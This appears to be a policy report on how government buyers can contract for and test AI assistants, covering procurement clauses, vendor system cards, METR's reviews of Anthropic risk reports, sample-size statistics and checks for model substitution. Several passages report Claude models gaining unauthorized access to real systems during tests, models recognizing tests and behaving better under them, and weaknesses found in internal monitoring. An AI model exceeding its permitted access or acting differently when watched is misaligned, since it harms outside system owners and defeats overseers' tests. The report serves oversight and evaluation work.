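California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 in March 2026, directing state agencies to recommend certifications in which AI vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These certifications would describe a vendor's policies rather than how its models behave. The order contains no contract terms, so its effect depends on what the agencies write and whether anyone checks the vendors' explanations.

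The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI leave more room for an outcome requirement. A group of public buyers and experts drafted them with the European Commission's support and updated them in March 2025. One version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one covers the rest. The clauses follow the Act's requirements on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and they provide for audits. The buyer and vendor also fill in annexes, including one on the accuracy the system should achieve and how to measure it.

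The benefits agency's 3 percent limit would fit well in such an annex. However, the European clauses are voluntary, and an annex's usefulness depends on how the official fills it in. A busy official could copy in the vendor's description of its product, which would provide roughly what GSA's clause does.

### Can a reseller answer for someone else's model?

Under the American rules, a vendor can meet nearly every requirement with evidence that it or its suppliers produced. The vendor chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. Zava, who advises private companies to borrow GSA's terms, argues that a buyer should keep control of the test cases and the method for judging the answers. He writes that if the buyer has no tests of its own, a trial period for a new model is "just a countdown". The federal clause allows agencies to run their own tests but does not require them to.

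Industry groups' response is partly about cost. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June changes but asked GSA to phase the rules in and lighten the compliance burden. That burden is heavier for small contracts, since a $50,000 independent evaluation would take 0.5% of a $10 million contract but 25% of a $200,000 one. This is a good reason to match the evidence required to the size and risk of the purchase, or to have agencies share the results of a single test, but a weaker reason to rely on self-assessment for a system that advises thousands of people on their benefits.

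Vendors can fairly withhold weights, source code and training records as trade secrets, but trade secrecy gives them little reason to stop a buyer from testing the product's outputs, which every user already sees.

BSA, a software industry association, also objected to the government's tests and asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". A vendor that fails a secret test cannot tell whether the test was fair or what to fix, but a vendor that knows the questions in advance can tune its model to them. An agency could address most of both concerns by publishing its scoring rules and a sample of the questions while keeping the other questions private. The June draft moved toward this by requiring the government to give a vendor enough information to understand a finding against it.

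The objection from resellers is harder to answer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in its response to the June draft, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), that most contractors do not build or run the models they supply. They cannot guarantee a model's neutrality, stop the developer's staff from reading conversations, or make the developer reveal intermediate steps. Developers typically do not tell their customers whether they have configured a model to comply with foreign law, yet the June draft required contractors to certify this within 30 days of award. The Coalition asked that contractors be protected from liability when they fail to comply because a developer refuses to cooperate.

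The budget office partly agrees. Vought acknowledges that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to help, and tells agencies to take that into account. But if the Coalition got the protection it wanted, the agency could have nobody to hold responsible, because the developer would not be a party to the contract and the reseller could blame the developer.

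GSA has tried to close this gap with flow-down, in which the main contractor must pass contract terms on to its subcontractors. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft extended these terms to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including some with no direct role in the government contract. The final version counts only companies that handle government data as subcontractors. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That approach makes sense for privacy but less sense for truthfulness. Suppose an integrator downloads a model and runs it on its own servers for the benefits agency. The developer never handles the agency's data, so it would seem to have no obligations under the clause, although it trained the model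 and knows the most about why the model gives false answers.

The main contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause. It shows compliance by collecting attestations from its subcontractors and recording its efforts to vet them. The agency may therefore receive a statement from the contractor that it holds a subcontractor's attestation, without test results from either company.

Resellers also have little control over when a model changes. If a developer retires a model, the contractor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to a successor as soon as there is one. Zava gives a current example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire one of its older Claude models on November 30. A reseller that took all five business days would have told its customers on October 7, leaving them 54 days,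 which is enough for the 30-day trial if the successor is already available and the agency has its questions ready.

The Coalition's argument is strongest for facts that only the developer knows, such as how it trained the model or which of its staff can read the conversations. It does not apply to every requirement in the clause. A reseller can ask the assistant 1,000 eligibility questions as easily as the developer can, count the false answers, and repeat the test after each update. It could then promise a maximum rate of false answers without access to the model's internals. The reseller would bear the risk that the developer's later changes raise that rate, and would presumably charge for the risk or negotiate the right to stay on the older version.

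## How reliable are AI vendors' reports on their own models?

An agency that follows the budget office's memo will receive a system card, or a similar document, for the model behind its assistant. The card serves the same purpose as an accessibility report in a software purchase, but an AI developer has much more control over what its report measures than a software vendor does.

### One row and one entry

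W3C set the test for the color-contrast row of an accessibility report, so the vendor decides only how carefully to check. A vendor whose system card reports that a model answered 6 percent of 1,000 factual questions falsely may also have chosen the test.

| | Contrast row | False-answer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | W3C | The developer |
| Pass mark | 4.5 to 1 | None, or one the developer sets |
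| Product described | The version named on the cover page | The model as the developer set it up for the test |
| What a buyer can check | Any text color, in about a minute | The model's answers to the buyer's own questions |
| What a buyer can't easily check | Every color in every state | The 6 percent itself, unless the developer publishes the questions, settings and grading rules |

Even an honestly reported figure depends on choices the buyer may not see. If a model answers 640 questions correctly and 60 incorrectly, and declines to answer another 300, its error rate is 6 percent of all questions but 8.6 percent of those it answered. A rival that answers all 1,000 and gets 70 wrong has an error rate of 7 percent on both measures, so the first model looks better on one and worse on the other.

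AI developers can also change the thresholds they judge their own models against, whereas software vendors can't change the contrast ratio that accessibility standards require. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which assesses the potential of its Claude models to cause catastrophes, lists two thresholds that the company had updated since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for the changes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart.

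It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a vendor's warning threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive non-public data from Anthropic when it examined the company's claims about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

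### When the tested model is not the one on sale

In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta earned that ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it disclosed in the small print of its announcement. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. A buyer who relied on the advertised ranking would have been evaluating a model that Meta did not offer.

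Differences between the tested model and the released product can also make the product look worse than it is. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with its released models, and that one was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls this standard for such tests. It makes sense for measuring what a model can do, since a filter that blocks the attempt would hide the ability. But a buyer wants to know how the product behaves with its safeguards on, which requires a different test.

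### How much do developers disclose?

The closest AI equivalent to a collection of completed accessibility forms is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their flagship models. Published indicators define adequate disclosure on subjects such as training data, computing power, risk tests and use after release. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. The companies could respond to their scores.

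The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this fall. The fall overstates how much more secretive developers became, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, none of which scored well. Still, six companies lost points from one year to the next. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six each, which the change of indicators could easily explain. Some disclosures did disappear. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use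 in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was much higher than in the index's first year.

Developers generally publish many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may be repeating memorized answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it will handle a caller's question about housing benefit.

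Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. On average, the four in this group earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may ask for this information and get it, which would be encouraging for public buyers. But four companies are little evidence for this, and one of them, Amazon, ranked in the middle of the table.

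The index measures completeness rather than accuracy. A high score means a developer gave informative answers on most subjects, as a vendor does when it fills in the remarks on an accessibility form. Only someone with access to other evidence can check whether the answers are right.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed parts of several Anthropic reports. Its October 2026 review covers misalignment, meaning a model acting against the intentions of its developers or users, in settings where the damage could be catastrophic. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

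Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims. The most important are that its models are unlikely to conceal strong abilities, that the misalignment it already knows about would do little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior. If something did go wrong, Anthropic expected its safeguards to limit the harm in most scenarios. These safeguards include monitoring the models' work inside the company, confining them to isolated environments and reviewing the code they write.

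Anthropic based its claim about unnoticed misalignment on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and alignment tests. Two of these, taken alone, led it to conclude only that such misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Two tests that each miss a misaligned model one time in five will both miss it one time in 25 if their failures are unrelated. But if the model recognizes the tests and behaves well in both, they could both miss it one time in five. Anthropic says in its report's list of limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

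Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more access for some earlier reviews. It also interviewed staff about Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions for a review of Claude Opus 4.6, published in March 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed the October 2025 review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected the conclusions.

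The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards. The argument from limited capability stops applying as models improve, so a buyer could not assume that it covered next year's model, even if the developer trained and monitored it in the same way.

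They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", because they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a high risk is 10 percent before anyone investigates, and that the investigation returns "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low. If it also returns "low" 60 percent of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the chance of a high risk only to about 6.6 percent. If it makes that mistake just 5 percent of the time, the same result reduces the chance to about 0.6 percent. The report's rating would be the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell how much it is worth without knowing how often the method misses a high risk.

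The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Updates* describes an earlier test in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026 also revealed new vulnerabilities.

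Anthropic argued in its February report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this report, too, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterward. In these reviews, METR mostly objected that Anthropic was more confident than its evidence justified, and did not find that Anthropic had reported false results.

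Outside readers can check only part of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in a wider study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help competitors. That is plausible, but the public still has to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

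METR's findings also mostly concern Anthropic, because Anthropic gave it access. A company that shares nothing avoids such criticism, so buyers should not take a lack of criticism as a good sign.

### Why vendors sometimes publish bad news

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered this set in August while assembling files for METR.

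Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test, because a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

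Several things made these disclosures likely. Anthropic had to notify the organizations that owned the systems, and they could have gone public themselves. The transcripts still existed and could be searched. Outsiders were also testing Anthropic's models. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The subject was already in the news because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the same month as Anthropic's first announcement.

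Anthropic has also disclosed a failure that outsiders would have had much more trouble finding. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' chats. The Next Web puts the number of those chats at about 133 million. Anthropic disclosed the failure in a document published in August and, according to ai.rud.is, retroactively revised an earlier risk rating. Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights other admissions in that document, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources.

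Fear of exposure doesn't explain these admissions very well. One reason for them may be that Anthropic had already published one such report in February and was expected to produce another. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also has a commercial and political reason for candor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which he describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for its rivals by showing that responsible development is possible. That strategy works only if people believe what Anthropic reports. A vendor that relies less on a reputation for safety would gain less from admitting problems.

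The filter gap also shows that even a candid vendor cannot report problems it doesn't know about. When Anthropic published its *Risk Report* in February 2026, the filters had been off for contractors for about nine months, and the company had not noticed.

Vendors' explanations deserve more suspicion than their admissions. According to the critic's list that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. On August 31, Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the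 systems were real. All these explanations concerned the same break-ins, and the first was the most comfortable for a company that sells the models.

Anthropic noted that its earlier system cards had described both problems. A buyer who read those cards closely would have had some warning. But no public standard defines how much motivated reasoning is too much, so the buyer could not have looked up whether the model passed.

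### How far the accessibility record carries over

Like database vendors, AI developers report on products they want to sell. Careful developers can also look worse, since one that searches 481 million transcripts will find incidents that a less thorough rival misses. Omissions that come from not looking, like the filter gap, are therefore likely to be common in system cards too.

The error rates for accessibility reports cannot be applied to AI system cards. DeLancey could count wrong answers because every vendor had answered the same questions and a scanner could check them. Many entries in a system card cannot be checked against an outside standard. A developer can also report its own test accurately and still give buyers a false idea of the product, as Meta did with its ranking. No comparable error rate for system cards seems to exist, and one would be hard to define.

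AI models also go out of date faster than most library databases. The index published in December 2025 scored OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and by the following September METR was evaluating Claude Opus 5.5. Some accessibility reports were still accurate after two years, but a system card that old may describe a model the vendor no longer sells.

The time needed to check a claim depends on the claim. Zavala and Reidsma needed three to five minutes to find accessibility faults in a library platform, while one METR employee needed three weeks to probe part of one company's monitoring, even with the company's cooperation. No benefits agency could do that for each purchase. A claim about false answers is much closer to the accessibility case, because the agency can test the model with its own questions.

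Large AI developers attract more expert scrutiny than the publishers of library databases, which may make them more careful about the figures they publish. For a buyer, though, the greater risk is probably a correct figure about a different model, configuration or set of questions. The benefits agency should ask which version the developer tested, with which filters and instructions, and how the developer counted questions that the model declined. It can also use the weaknesses the developer discloses in the card to plan its own tests. If the developer reports that the model tends to invent legal citations, the agency can add questions that check for this to its 1,000 eligibility questions.

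## Can a buyer test a model's behavior for itself?

A system card describes the model that its developer tested. The benefits agency can test how its own assistant behaves by asking it questions, and GSA's clause gives the agency the right to do so. The answers are good evidence only if the agency asks enough questions of the right kind and tests the same assistant that will serve the public.

### From a promise to a pass mark

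Suppose the vendor promises that the assistant "rarely discloses personal data". Nobody can test that promise as written, so the agency has to make several decisions before testing, preferably while it is still writing the contract.

The agency first defines the population of prompts, meaning all the conversations the test should represent. Last year's inquiries to the agency are an obvious choice for ordinary use. It then defines a failure, such as the assistant revealing an address, a payment amount or the status of a claim to anyone without a right to it. It also has to choose whether to count answers or whole conversations, since a caller who asks ten questions gives the assistant ten chances to fail.

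Someone then has to grade the transcripts. The agency can make this easier by filling a test copy of its database with invented people. If an invented address appears in an answer to the wrong caller, the assistant has failed, and a simple text search will find the address. The search would miss a hint such as "your neighbor's claim went through last week", so the agency also needs people or another LLM to read the answers, and both make mistakes.

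Those mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant discloses data in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the grader catches 90 percent of disclosures but also flags 0.5 percent of harmless conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it will flag 9 of the 10 real disclosures and about 50 harmless conversations, so the apparent rate will be nearly six times the true one. A person who reads the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. The agency can estimate the grader's miss rate by planting known disclosures among the transcripts and counting how many the grader flags.

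Finally, the agency sets a limit and a confidence level, such as 1 in 10,000 conversations at 95 percent confidence. An assistant whose true rate is above the limit should then have less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

### How many conversations are enough?

If each conversation has a probability *p* of a disclosure, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no disclosures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

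*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, the agency needs about 30,000 conversations with no disclosures to show that the disclosure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If its grader catches only 90 percent of disclosures, it needs about 33,000.

| What the agency wants to show | Trials it needs |
|---|---|
| Rate below 1 in 100, with no failures | 300 |
| Rate below 1 in 1,000, with no failures | 3,000 |
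| Rate below 1 in 10,000, with no failures | 30,000 |
| Rate below 1 in 10,000, with one failure | 47,000 |
| Rise from 1 percent to 2 percent between versions | 2,300 on each version |
| Rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 between versions | 235,000 on each version |

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million queries a day will still disclose someone's data about 100 times a day. Testing for a much lower rate quickly becomes expensive, mostly because of the grading. A person who spends one minute grading each of 30,000 conversations would need 500 hours.

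A rule that allows no failures can also reject good assistants. An assistant with a true disclosure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, has about a 26 percent chance of at least one disclosure in 30,000 conversations. If the contract instead allows one failure in a test of 47,000 conversations, that assistant's chance of failing drops to about 8 percent. The contract should also limit retries, because an assistant exactly at the limit passes 5 percent of the time and would probably pass at least once in 14 tries.

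Testing the 3 percent limit on false answers takes far fewer trials, but 1,000 questions still leave some doubt about an assistant whose true error rate is close to the limit. An assistant with a true error rate of 3.5 percent will pass, by getting at least 970 answers right, roughly 20 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 2.5 percent will fail about 13 percent of the time.

After an update, the agency wants to know whether the assistant has become worse. The number of questions it needs for each version is approximately

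*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new error rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. With only 1,000 questions per version, the agency would miss a doubling of the error rate more than half the time. Asking both versions the same questions usually helps, because then a difference in difficulty cannot explain a difference in scores.

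These figures all assume independent trials. If an agency writes 300 questions and asks each one 100 times, its 30,000 answers aren't independent, because an assistant that gets a question right once will usually get it right again. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 answers give only about as much information as 600 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions and estimates a model's accuracy on questions beyond those in a test. It tried the method on 22 leading models and three public tests.

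### Prompts that the sample leaves out

A test that finds no failures in last year's inquiries supports a conclusion only about similar inquiries. If 2 percent of them were in Spanish, a sample of 30,000 contains about 600 Spanish conversations, and the bound for Spanish speakers alone is 3/600, or 1 in 200. An agency that wants a tighter bound for them has to sample more Spanish conversations. If Congress changes the eligibility rules in January, people will ask new questions that the old result does not cover.

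Random sampling is least useful for testing how the assistant handles deliberate attackers. Ordinary inquiries contain few attempts to extract other people's records, and someone who wants those records will reword the request until a version works. The agency can hire people to attack the assistant, but if they fail for a week, it learns only that those people could not find a way in during that time. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, leaves adversarial testing out of its guidance on automated evaluations.

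### Public questions and hidden ones

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data. Because developers do not adequately disclose the overlap, a buyer has no good way to correct a public score for memorized answers.

A dishonest vendor can also exploit public test questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a vendor could detect well-known test prompts, send them to the model it advertises, and answer all other prompts with a cheaper one.

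Hidden test questions avoid both problems, at least at first. In mid-2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to Defense One (2026), it begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet help an agency buying a text assistant.

Hidden questions can also become less useful over time. The vendor's servers must receive the questions to answer them, so the vendor could save them for training. The assistant's outputs would not directly reveal this, but the agency can look for signs of it by writing new questions each year and comparing the scores. If the assistant answers 97 percent of 1,000 old questions correctly but only 91 percent of 1,000 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the old questions have leaked or the new ones are harder.

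### Testing the whole assistant

In use, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation. It may also receive documents from the agency's files and have access to tools such as a claims database. Any of these can change its behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

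The agency should therefore test the assistant with the same instructions, documents, tools and filters that the public will get. A disclosure test on the model alone would be almost meaningless because, without access to the claims database, it has no claims to disclose.

Agents are harder to test. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of a serious error at each step, and the errors are independent, it has about a 40 percent chance of making at least one in a 50-step task. Each trial is a whole task, so the agency can run fewer trials, and 300 tasks without a serious error show only that the failure rate per task is below 1 percent. NAAIMES refers testers of agents to more specialized guidance because they must also consider the software around the model and the isolated environment in which it runs. Anthropic's break-ins show that mistakes in that environment can harm outsiders.

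### When a system recognizes the test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. It used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car runs on a laboratory's rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Laboratories had measured the test emissions correctly but missed this difference, which researchers at West Virginia University found by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

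Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. AI models can behave in a similar way even if nobody intended it. Developers and outside evaluators have found that current models sometimes recognize tests and sometimes behave differently when they do.

Suppose the benefits agency's assistant discloses data in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations, ten times the limit, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of 30,000 test conversations, it will disclose data in about six of the other 6,000 and almost certainly fail. If it recognizes 99 percent, only 300 conversations go unrecognized, and it has about a 74 percent chance of passing. At that rate, the agency would need 3 million test conversations to get 30,000 that the assistant did not recognize.

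The closest equivalent to a road test is to grade a random sample of real conversations after launch. If the agency grades 1,000 a month and finds no disclosures for a year, it can put the year's average rate below 1 in 4,000. These conversations also involve real users' questions and the deployed system prompt and tools. But graders have to read people's private inquiries, and any disclosure they find has already happened. A small pilot with close monitoring limits the harm while the agency collects its first few thousand conversations.

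### Has the vendor changed the model?

A test result may stop applying when the vendor changes the model. GSA's clause requires a notice only after the vendor identifies a decline, so the agency has good reason to look for changes itself. Researchers have made this cheap for buyers who can reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it prompts.

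*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends a service the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the service reports for the first piece of text in its reply. These probabilities vary a little even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages over many requests. Chauvin and colleagues used it to check 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. When they asked some of the providers about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. There is no independent record of what the providers did, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The test works only on services that report probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, 23 percent of the reachable services did.

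*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of a model's answers. It uses prompts for which two different first words are almost equally likely. Even a slight change to the model tends to stop one of those words from appearing. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78 percent of 131 services. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

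These checks detect any change, including harmless ones such as new hardware, but do not show whether the answers have become worse. The agency could therefore repeat its 1,000 questions whenever a check detects a change. A daily check could alert the agency within a week or so of an update, so it would not have to wait for the vendor to notice a decline.

Vendors can also miss problems in their own services. In 2025, technical faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their worst, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

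### Is it the model the agency paid for?

A reseller can save money by advertising an expensive model and answering some or all requests with a cheaper one. Asking the assistant which model it is does little to reveal the substitution. Cai and colleagues showed that a system prompt can instruct one model to claim it is another, and that models rarely give correct technical details about themselves.

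*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a service is running the model it claims to. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether answers differ more between the two sources than within each one. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as compression, which providers use to run a model more cheaply. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, including some from Amazon. A flag does not prove that a provider cheated, because a different setting or a software error can also change the answers.

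When Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that replaced 20 percent of a model's answers with those of a compressed version, the test's chance of detecting the change fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false-alarm rate. They also trained text classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, but these did no better than guessing.

Tests have improved since then, but they still miss some substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, estimates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for differences that affect all answers, such as the provider's settings, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent substitution in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services no more than 6.9 percent of the time. Under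 comparable conditions, Gao and colleagues' test and a more recent one detected nothing.

In one of the other three settings, *API-TAIL* almost never detected an older model from the same family, even when that model wrote a quarter of the answers. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so an agency cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need the model's weights. The tester asks about obscure facts near the limit of the model's knowledge, where it often repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models give different ones. The tester records these answers from the developer's official service and compares them with the reseller's. Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from its own earlier ones 4.3 percent of the time, but answers from a service selling it on one reseller's platform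 differed 47.9 percent of the time.

In controlled trials, the method detected all 155 full substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. With so few checks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17 percent. A later run on more recent models added 28 checks without a false alarm, which lowers that bound to about 7 percent if the two sets are comparable. Substitution is again harder to detect when only some of the answers come from a cheap substitute. With two rounds of questions, the method had a 95 percent chance of detecting the substitute only once the substitute handled 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the models. A check of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, not counting the initial cost of preparing the questions.

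In the field, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services on six resale platforms, and six of the seven sold Claude models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results among unofficial resellers that get around developers' regional restrictions. Eleven of 24 services failed an identity test, and a Google model that answered 83.8 percent of medical exam questions correctly through the official service answered only about 37 percent correctly through the resellers. A federal agency is unlikely to buy from sellers like these, so its risk is probably lower than their failure rate suggests. But it could still buy from an ordinary contractor that resells a model through its own software, so a check that costs less than a dollar seems worthwhile. One check is not enough, because a seller that passes could switch models the next day.

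Special hardware could give stronger evidence. Some chips can run a model in a protected area and produce a cryptographic record of which model is running. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small model, using this feature reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3 percent. But the vendor has to offer the feature, and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and have a reliable fingerprint of the correct model. The record also would not show whether the model's answers are accurate.

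Many models can reason for longer on an answer at a higher price. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit whether a service delivers the reasoning effort it charges for.

### What federal testers can do so far

Few benefits agencies employ statisticians who could design all this, but the federal government has begun to build some testing expertise that agencies can share. In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates leading AI models. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), NIST promises guidelines for testing AI before agencies deploy it and tools for measuring its performance afterward. GSA says that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work, and that the two will write checklists for other agencies.

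The agreement centers on USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models, which opened in 2025. The platform includes evaluation tools, and GSA presents it as a place where federal employees can explore models before their agencies decide what to buy. In June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

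CAISI has shown that it can test models independently. Its published evaluations include those of two Chinese models with public weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Its methods for buyers are less mature. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which requested comments on CAISI's draft guide to automated testing, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) announced a separate framework to help organizations assess AI systems for their own uses.

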